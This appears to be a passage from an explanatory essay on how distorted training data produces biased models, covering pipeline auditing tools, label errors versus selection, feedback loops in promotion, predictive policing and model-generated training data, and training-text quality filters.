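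This agreement is weaker evidence than the COMPAS results. Ravishankar and colleagues didn't know which subgroup the extra stops had distorted, so they used the one that Bias Scan reported and assumed a single Δ for everyone in it. They attribute the 16% shortfall to that simplification. They also call the high-probability stops only "less biased", because police still chose which neighbourhoods to patrol. The experiment measures the difference between two ways of policing, so someone who distrusts both will learn little from it about the true population.

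### Checking the data before training

An auditor who can see how the school prepared its data can look for lost records directly. Fairness researchers seldom do this. Schelter, Guha and Grafberger (2024) note in *Automated Provenance-Based Screening of ML Data Preparation Pipelines* that academic studies typically start from finished datasets, whereas real applications first combine, filter and encode several raw files.

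The free Python library mlinspect monitors data preprocessing steps. *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, by Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, illustrates it with a hospital that wants to predict which patients will have serious complications. The hospital's script joins a table of patients to a table of medical histories, which drops anyone without a matching history. It then keeps only patients from certain counties, who may differ in age or race from the rest. It fills in the most common race where a patient's race is missing. It also deletes the age column early, so a later check by age would be impossible.

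As the script runs, mlinspect records each step and keeps each patient's age group and race attached to their row, even after the script deletes those columns. It counts the groups before and after each step and issues a warning if their shares change by more than a limit the user sets. *mlinspect* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example of four people, two aged 60 and two aged 20. A filter on postcode removes one of the 20-year-olds, which changes the split from 50/50 to about 67/33. The warning points to the line of code responsible, which no test of the finished model could do.

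Checking group shares is the wrong way to detect the distortion in the school, though. Losing 275 of B's passes lowers B's share of the files from 50% to 46.3%, but so does losing 275 of B's records at random, which leaves B's pass rate almost unchanged. The check can also miss a severe distortion completely. If a filter removes 275 of B's passes and 275 of A's fails, each group still makes up half of the data, but the gap in pass rates grows from 5 to nearly 22 points.

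The remedy is to count records by both group and outcome before and after each step. If 825 of B's 1,100 passes and all 900 of its fails survive a step, the selection ratio for that step is 0.75. The auditor can calculate this without a model or trusted test data. However, this method measures only losses inside the script, and can't account for data that was missing before it ran, such as records destroyed by a flood or crimes that nobody reported.

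Grafberger, Groth and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines* that the mlinspect software skips operations it doesn't recognise and continues, so the absence of a warning may just mean that a step went unchecked. The *mlinspect* page on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software, lists the last change to the code as more than two years old.

### One set of files, several histories

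An auditor often has only the training data, without the raw files or trusted outcomes. Favier and colleagues work out what an auditor can learn from such data. They assume that the underlying world is fair and that either label errors or outcome-dependent selection then distorted the records, to an extent that depends only on a person's group and outcome. They define fairness in two ways: both groups have the same overall rate of good outcomes, or people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group. Each combination of distortion type and fairness definition limits what the distorted data can look like.

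| Fair world | Distortion | Condition on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal overall rates | label errors | the possible true rates for the two groups overlap |
| Equal overall rates | selection | none |
| Same features, same chance | label errors | one group's chances are a linear function of the other's |
| Same features, same chance | selection | one group's odds are a constant multiple of the other's |

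The first condition works because mislabelling makes even certain outcomes look uncertain. If some kind of student passes every time in the records, a clerk can't have been turning passes into fails. From the highest recorded chances in a group, one can therefore calculate a range for its true rate:

from 1 − (rate of bad outcomes / highest chance of a bad outcome) to (rate of good outcomes / highest chance of a good outcome)

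One of their invented datasets has 100 people.

| Degree | Men with a good outcome | Women with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Some men are certain to have a good outcome and others are certain to have a bad one, so the men's labels must be correct and their true rate is 71%. The true rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 41%. Because 71% is outside that range, label errors can't explain the data if men and women have equal true rates overall.

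Label errors fit the data if men and women with the same degree have the same chance of a good outcome. The women's recorded rate is two thirds of the men's at every level, which would result if a third of women's good outcomes were recorded as bad. Selection doesn't fit under the same assumption, because the ratio of women's odds to men's differs between levels. The women's odds are a third of the men's at master's level, but among people with doctorates the women's odds are 2 and the men's are infinite.

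Selection is consistent with the first kind of world, as it always is. If the men's records are complete, it requires only that women's good outcomes were about 15% as likely to be kept in the sample as their bad ones. The records may also be accurate, and the gap a real result of past treatment. Favier and colleagues leave this possibility out because they assume a fair world, but no dataset can exclude it.

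The choice matters for individuals. A woman with a master's degree has a 75% chance of a good outcome if the labels are wrong, 87% if good outcomes are missing, and 50% if the records are accurate. Favier and colleagues prove that even after someone chooses a fair world and a type of distortion, many different amounts of distortion fit the same data. Each amount implies its own cutoffs for the groups, and the data don't show which amount is right.

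As in the first section, different histories can produce the same pass rate. At least four are consistent with the 47.8% pass rate in the school's files on group B.

| What happened | True pass rate in B | Accuracy of predicting a fail for everyone in B |
|---|---|---|
| Worse teaching, complete files | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Worse teaching, 25% of passes lost | 55% | 45% |
| Equal pass rates, 39% of passes lost | 60% | 40% |
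| Equal pass rates, 20% of passes recorded as fails | 60% | 40% |

Features help a little in telling label errors from selection. Favier and colleagues suggest switching each person's group in a trained model and comparing the two sets of scores. A straight-line relation between the scores would point to label errors, while a constant ratio between their odds would point to selection. The two patterns are hard to tell apart unless the scores cover a wide range. When selection with a δ of 0.75 acts on true chances between 40% and 60%, the result departs from a straight line by only about 0.3 percentage points in the middle of the range. For true chances between 10% and 90%, it departs by about 4.5 points. The comparison also assumes that group membership makes no difference to people with the same features, so it can't test for a historical gap between such people.

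Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions require knowing the exact probabilities in the data, which nobody does. In the invented dataset, a single unsuccessful man with a doctorate would remove the certainty that the first test relies on.

### Correcting a model for a stated distortion

Since the data can't answer the question, another approach is to write the assumption down and train the model accordingly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) does this with ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with a given probability.

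Suppose the auditor believes that a clerk recorded 20% of B's passes as fails. A neural network predicts the chance that each student really passed. For students in B, the auditor adds a rule that multiplies this chance by 0.8, the probability that the clerk recorded a pass correctly, to get the chance of a recorded pass. A 60% chance of really passing becomes a 48% chance of a recorded pass. Training adjusts the network so that the converted chances fit the school's records. The network therefore learns the chance that a student really passed, even though it is trained only on recorded results. After training, the school removes the rule and uses the network alone.

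Adriaensen and colleagues provide ready-made rules for label errors, badly measured features and historical bias, but none for missing records. The same idea would work for the school's lost passes, with a rule that multiplies B's odds of passing by 0.75.

Their treatment of historical bias replaces a disadvantaged person's features, such as a low income, with the ones that person might have had without discrimination, and predicts the outcome from those. A lender might choose this method to offset past discrimination. But if the disadvantage persists, the model will overestimate how likely these people are to repay.

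When the stated assumption was true, the method performed almost as well as a model trained on correct labels, in tests on simulated data with a known rate of label errors. When the groups really differed, it removed only the false part of the gap, while methods that force equal selection rates removed the whole gap. With a true error rate of 30%, results were best when the rule also used 30%, and small mistakes in that number did little harm.

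Adriaensen and colleagues also trained models on the guesses mentioned earlier about 856 pupils. Those guesses were biased against boys because the researchers who collected them had primed the guessers. When tested on the pupils' real exam results, the method had a higher F1 score than the other corrections but a lower one than a model trained on those results. Simpler rules, including one that assumed nobody had wrongly guessed a pass, did better than the full set. This may be because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, too few to estimate that kind of error well.

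These results depended on trusted data, because the researchers estimated the error rates for the pupils from the real exam results. The training data can't supply them. If the program tries to learn the error rate and the network together, a recorded pass rate of 48% could equally mean a true rate of 60% with 20% errors or a true rate of 48% with none. For someone who has to estimate an error rate from a small trusted sample, Adriaensen and colleagues give the number of people required as

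n ≥ log(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and γ is the desired confidence. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, this comes to about 184 students in B who really passed.

That may be too imprecise for a group close to the cutoff. Suppose B's true pass rate is 55% and the clerk recorded 13% of the passes as fails. If the auditor estimates 3%, the corrected pass rate is 49.3% and the crude model still predicts a fail for everyone in B. An estimate of 8% would give 52% and the right prediction. To get within 5 points of the true error rate, the auditor needs about 740 passes according to the formula, which allows for the worst case. If the error rate is near 13%, about 175 would usually be enough.

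### Matching trusted records to the files

An auditor who has only the training files can measure the gap in them and rule out a few explanations. If she also has the raw files, she can calculate the selection ratio of every step between the two. With trusted test outcomes, she can find the groups with wrong predictions and estimate how far to correct their odds, but the outcomes don't identify the cause. For example, if a clerk recorded 13% of B's passes as fails, the predicted failure rate would be 52.2%, the same as if a quarter of B's passes had been lost, so the Bias Scan score in the crude model would also be the same.

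To separate these causes, the auditor can check each student on a trusted list against the training files. Suppose the complete results for one year cover 400 students from B, of whom 220 passed. If the files contain all 180 fails but only 165 of the passes, records have gone missing and the selection ratio is 0.75. The 95% interval for the share of passes that survived would run from about 69% to 81%. If all 400 students are there but 29 of the passes appear as fails, the clerk recorded those results incorrectly. This check takes far fewer students than the search with Bias Scan because the auditor observes the losses directly instead of inferring them from predictions. To apply the result to other years, she has to assume that the school kept its records in much the same way throughout.

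Matching can't help with selective labels, because no list shows how rejected applicants would have done on the course.

The trusted list also gives an estimate of B's true pass rate, 55% compared with 60% in A. With 400 students, the interval around that estimate runs from about 50% to 60%, so one year's results may not be enough to confirm a 5-point historical gap. A longer list would narrow the interval, but the auditor would need evidence about the teaching to find out whether worse teaching caused the gap.

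## Does the effect grow over repeated rounds of selection?

An auditor who checks one year's results against the files has to assume that the school keeps its records the same way every year. Even if it does, the damage can either stay constant or grow. Suppose that 55% of group B pass each year and the school loses a quarter of the passes. If each year's results go through this loss only once, B's pass rate in the files is 47.8% every year. If the school keeps a single archive and loses a quarter of the remaining passes each year, the odds of passing in the files shrink by a quarter each time, and the pass rate falls to 47.8%, then 40.7%, 34.0% and 27.9%.

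In both cases the size of the loss stays the same. In a *feedback loop*, the result of one round changes the selection in the next. For example, the school might use this year's files to decide whom to admit next year, which determines whose results it will have. A loop can make a gap grow, shrink or hold steady.

### A small rating bias and eight levels of promotion

The best-known simulation of repeated selection, by Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich in 1996, has no feedback loop. It modeled a company with eight levels, from 500 employees at the bottom to 10 at the top. Performance ratings followed a bell curve with the same spread for men and women, but the simulation added a small amount to men's ratings. In each cycle, 15% of employees left at random, the highest-rated people one level down filled the vacancies, and equal numbers of men and women joined at the bottom.

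The researchers set the bonus so that gender explained either 1% or 5% of the variation in ratings. With equal numbers of men and women, a share r² of the variation corresponds to a difference of

2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations, which is 0.20 for 1% and 0.46 for 5%. Women ended up with 35% of the top jobs under the smaller bias and 29% under the larger one.

The earlier example of a single test cutoff also had a gap of 0.20 standard deviations, and B made up 38% of the people above the highest cutoff. The results are similar because employees keep their ratings, so several promotions in a row work much like one very high cutoff. Women's share falls because each level recruits from people already selected by the same biased ratings, not because the bias is stronger at the top of the company.

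The result depends on strong assumptions. In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the simulation and found that men's advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. The advantage also requires that the difference in average ratings stays constant and that people leave at random, at a low, constant rate. The effect was weaker when leaving depended more on performance. A difference in how widely men's and women's ratings vary could matter more than a difference in their averages.

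In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) simulated companies of three sizes, from 757 managers to more than 27,000. With the 5% rating bias alone, women's share of the upper levels stayed above the 17% they were trying to reproduce. But when they combined this bias with a division between line jobs, which lead to top management, and support jobs, women made up only 5% of chief executives in the largest company. A small rating bias may therefore explain only part of the shortage of women at the top.

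Later models add a feedback loop. In *Insidious Nonetheless*, Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021) cite evidence that women face more discrimination where fewer women work, and let the bias in their simulated company depend partly on how many women work there. In the first version of their model, which had no such loop, frequent small biases, such as giving women slightly less credit for each success, had more effect than rare large ones, such as giving men more of the projects that can make a career.

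### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system. They ran it on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and used health survey data to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. When the simulated patrols found extra crime in the targeted places, the algorithm targeted those places even more.

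The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, points out in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because the patrols would make even a representative set of records unrepresentative. However, the study was a simulation and didn't use any of the predictions PredPol actually made for police (The Markup, 2021).

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol that district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

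If both districts have the same crime rate, each district's long-run share of the patrols is random, but on average it equals that district's share of the starting records. In the Oakland data, the district with the most incidents had 609 incidents, and a randomly chosen district had 7. If their crime rates were equal, the first district would on average keep 99% of the patrols indefinitely. The historical gap in the records would not tend to grow, but nothing would correct it.

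When the rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Suppose a city divides 1,000 patrols a month between districts A and B in proportion to the incidents found in each the month before. Using the example rates from Ensign and colleagues, 10% of patrols find a crime in A and 11% in B.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B | B's share of incidents |
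|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 | 57.1% |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 42.9 | 62.8 | 59.4% |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24.2 | 83.4 | 77.5% |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 91.6% |

B should get 52.4% of the patrols to match the crime rates. But the number of incidents found depends on the number of patrols as well as the crime rate, so B's slightly higher crime rate counts again every month, and the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth each time.

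Dividing each district's incidents by its patrols removes the problem. In month 4 this gives 42.9/429 = 0.10 for A and 62.8/571 = 0.11 for B, so B's share returns to 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records at random. They keep an incident from A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and the reverse for B. If p is A's share of the patrols, the expected numbers of incidents kept are in the ratio

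p × 0.10 × (1 − p) to (1 − p) × 0.11 × p

The patrol shares cancel, leaving 0.10 to 0.11. This is outcome-dependent selection that undoes an earlier distortion.

Patrols concentrate more slowly when the city keeps its records for longer. The table assumes the city uses only the latest month's records. If it instead starts with 50 incidents from each district and never deletes any, B's expected share of patrols is about 55% after a year, 58% after four years and only 65% after a century. The proof that B eventually gets every patrol is correct, but with districts this similar, that would take far too long to happen in practice.

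In their own simulations, Ensign and colleagues used limited memory and larger differences between districts. In one, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the urn model assigned essentially all patrols to Oakland's busiest district, which should have received 57% or 61% of them, depending on the district it was paired with. They also ran PredPol's algorithm on the latest 180 days of records. Over a simulated year, its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level, although they fluctuated around that level once the correction was applied.

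Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report crimes wherever the police are. If reports and police discoveries carry equal weight in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, only about a point too high. Between Oakland's busiest district and the randomly chosen one, it gives the busiest about 66% instead of 61%. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate. If people in one district report more readily, the patrols will settle at the wrong level.

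### Predictions that become labels

The output of one model can also become training data for the next. In Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), some people tag their photographs by hand and others accept a model's tags. A developer then trains a new model on all the tagged photographs.

Suppose each round adds m photographs with human tags and k with the model's tags. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can exceed the bias in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias never exceeds the bias in the human tags by more than

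δ × (m + k) / m

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the excess bias in the data has settled at b. The model's excess bias is then at most b + δ, and the model supplies a share k/(m + k) of the new tags. At that maximum, b = k(b + δ)/(m + k), which gives b = kδ/m. The limit for the model's own excess bias is therefore kδ/m + δ, which is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new tags and 5δ if it supplies 80%, but there is no limit if it supplies all of them.

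The proof assumes that the human tags keep coming from the original distribution, and that δ holds whatever tags the data contain and does not rise as the dataset grows. It also assumes that the kinds of photographs stay the same, so it does not cover policing or admissions, where predictions help decide which cases enter the data.

A small δ is most likely when a model's predictions vary as much as the real labels do. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers, where two thirds are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always predicts the more likely job labels everyone a nurse. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time preserves the original proportions in the data for the next round, but it is less accurate. Its random picks are right 56% of the time, while always predicting "nurse" is right 67%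 of the time.

In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by just 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved over the same period because the dataset kept growing.

The result was much worse on the photographs of activities that Zhao and colleagues had used. In activities where women made up about 70% of the people shown, the first model already predicted "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, it predicted "woman" 97% of the time. The first model, trained before any feedback, produced 20 points of this 27-point gap, and the loop added the other 7. The loop also made predictions of "man" more common in activities that leaned towards men, widening the gap there too.

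Taori and Hashimoto also trained the small language model GPT-2 partly on its own sentence completions. When the model searched for the most likely completion, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, exceeding the theoretical limit. With random sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The search method lacks the guarantee on δ that the proof requires.

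### Training on generated examples

Models can generate training examples as well as labels. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image models. In some chains, each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. In others, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's images.

In the chains of classifiers, accuracy on two sets of coloured digits fell by 10 to 15 points over 40 generations, and the gaps in selection rates and error rates between the groups grew. On the simpler set, the difference in accuracy between the groups stayed small, so both groups lost about the same amount of accuracy. When generators were also trained on one another's pictures of celebrities, the minority group eventually disappeared from the images.

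The results for faces are harder to interpret because poor starting models could account for much of the damage. On FairFace, the first classifier was only 57% accurate at predicting gender, where guessing would give about 50%. The classifiers for the celebrity pictures performed close to chance from the start because the first generator reproduced the data inaccurately.

Training on an even mixture of real and generated data greatly slowed the decline. Wyllie and colleagues also tried choosing each training batch so that every combination of group and label appeared about equally often. This narrowed the gaps on the digits and the celebrity pictures but not on FairFace, where the generator produced too few usable faces of most races.

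They also show how errors in a chain of classifiers can go unnoticed. When they tested each classifier on labels from the previous one, accuracy was nearly 100% and the error-rate gap was close to zero. The school had a milder version of this problem when it tested its model on the damaged files.

In a more recent experiment with text, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then trained for five rounds on biographies written by models from earlier rounds. In the "openings" version, the model completed the openings of real biographies, and in the "examples" version, it wrote new ones after seeing three real ones. In each round, they either continued training the latest model or started again from an earlier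 one.

After each round, the model read human-written biographies and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The table gives a score based on the squared differences between the model's success rates for men and women, so higher scores mean larger gaps.

| Round | Continued, openings | Continued, examples | Restarted, openings | Restarted, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
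| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic text consistently amplifies gender bias before other measures show severe damage. The first round fits this well, since the score rose in all four versions while results on a standard general-knowledge test hardly changed in most of them. The later rounds are less clear. In the third column, most of the rise came in the first round and the score then showed no steady trend, which looks more like a one-time distortion than a growing one. The score can also move by 4 points from one round to the next.

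In the second column, the gap almost returned to its starting level, but the model's accuracy on professions fell from 80% to 72%. Its score on the general knowledge test fell from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-choice questions. A shrinking gap may therefore be a sign that the model is getting worse overall.

The gap grew even in the "openings" versions, where about half of the training text was human-written but served only as prompts. It is unclear from this experiment whether the same would happen with much larger models, or with training sets that mix in complete human-written biographies.

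### Filters for training text

Developers also use models to decide which human-written text enters the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a *quality filter*, a simple classifier that scores web pages by how much they resemble chosen sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter, using Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as examples of good text, and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

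The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from places that were more urban, wealthier and better educated. Each link was modest when the researchers held the other factors constant. One extra point on a 100-point scale went with a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population, a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, or a doubling of house prices. But the differences add up. By these estimates, a school's newspaper would score about 8 points lower than another's if the school had a quarter as many students and was in a county where the urban share was 50 points lower, the share of adults with degrees was 30 points lower, and houses cost a quarter as much.

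School and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. Subject matter had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter wasn't a good guide to other kinds of quality either. It scored reliable and unreliable news sources about equally, and its scores for essays in an English test correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks.

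This is good evidence that a filter can select unevenly between groups without any information about who wrote the text. It doesn't show that a language model trained on the filtered text would be less accurate for students from poor or rural areas. Gururangan and colleagues trained no such model, partly to protect the student writers' privacy. They mention separate work in which aggressive use of this filter made a model worse at later tasks, but we can't tell from a general decline whether one group lost more than another.

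The study also covers only one round of selection. Running the same filter again with the same cutoff would remove nothing more, because everything left has already passed. The effect could grow if developers trained each new filter on text that the previous one had accepted, since the definition of good text might then become narrower each time.

### Growth, stability and decay

A simple calculation shows how outside data can stop a gap from growing. Suppose each new training set contains a share h of fresh, sound records in which the gap between A and B is 5 points. The rest comes from the previous model, which makes any gap in its training data 20% wider. If the gap in one round's data is g, the gap in the next round's data is

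5h + 1.2 × (1 − h) × g

| Share of fresh records | Part of the old gap carried forward | Long-run gap in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 6.25 points |
| 20% | 0.96 | 25 points |
| 10% | 1.08 | grows until it reaches a ceiling |

The gap stays the same size when one sixth of the records are fresh. With fewer fresh records, it grows, because the model adds more to the gap than they remove. A model that narrowed the gap by 20% each round would halve it in about three rounds without outside data, but the result would be wrong if the original gap was real.

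Outside data helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. If every new batch of records is missing a quarter of B's passes, the school also has to give the remaining passes more weight, much as the police have to divide the number of incidents by the number of patrols.

The effect also depends on whether outcomes exist for everyone, including students the school rejects. In the school with both distortions, the files contain 825 passes and 900 fails from B, so the crude model predicts a fail for every student in B. If the school then admits nobody from B, it gets no new results from the group, so the model's accuracy for B stays at 45% indefinitely, even if the school never loses another record.

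Now suppose B has 500 applicants a year and all take the course. About 275 will pass and 225 will fail each year. After two years the files will contain about 1,375 passes and 1,350 fails, and the prediction will change to a pass. If the school instead admits only 50 applicants from B each year, chosen at random, each year will add only about five more passes than fails, and the change will take more than 15 years. Counting each of the 50 as ten applicants would shorten this to about two years on average, though with more risk of a chance error.

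A mistake in B's favour would correct itself. If the files showed a 52% pass rate for a group in which only 45% would pass, the school would admit its members and soon see more of them fail than expected. Overly pessimistic predictions can therefore persist in admissions data for much longer than overly optimistic ones.

In policing, even an overestimate of crime can persist, because the software counts incidents and a patrol that finds nothing leaves no record. If officers logged every patrol, the city could compare incidents per patrol across districts and correct the estimate. The city would still learn nothing about a district that received no patrols, unless residents reported crimes there.
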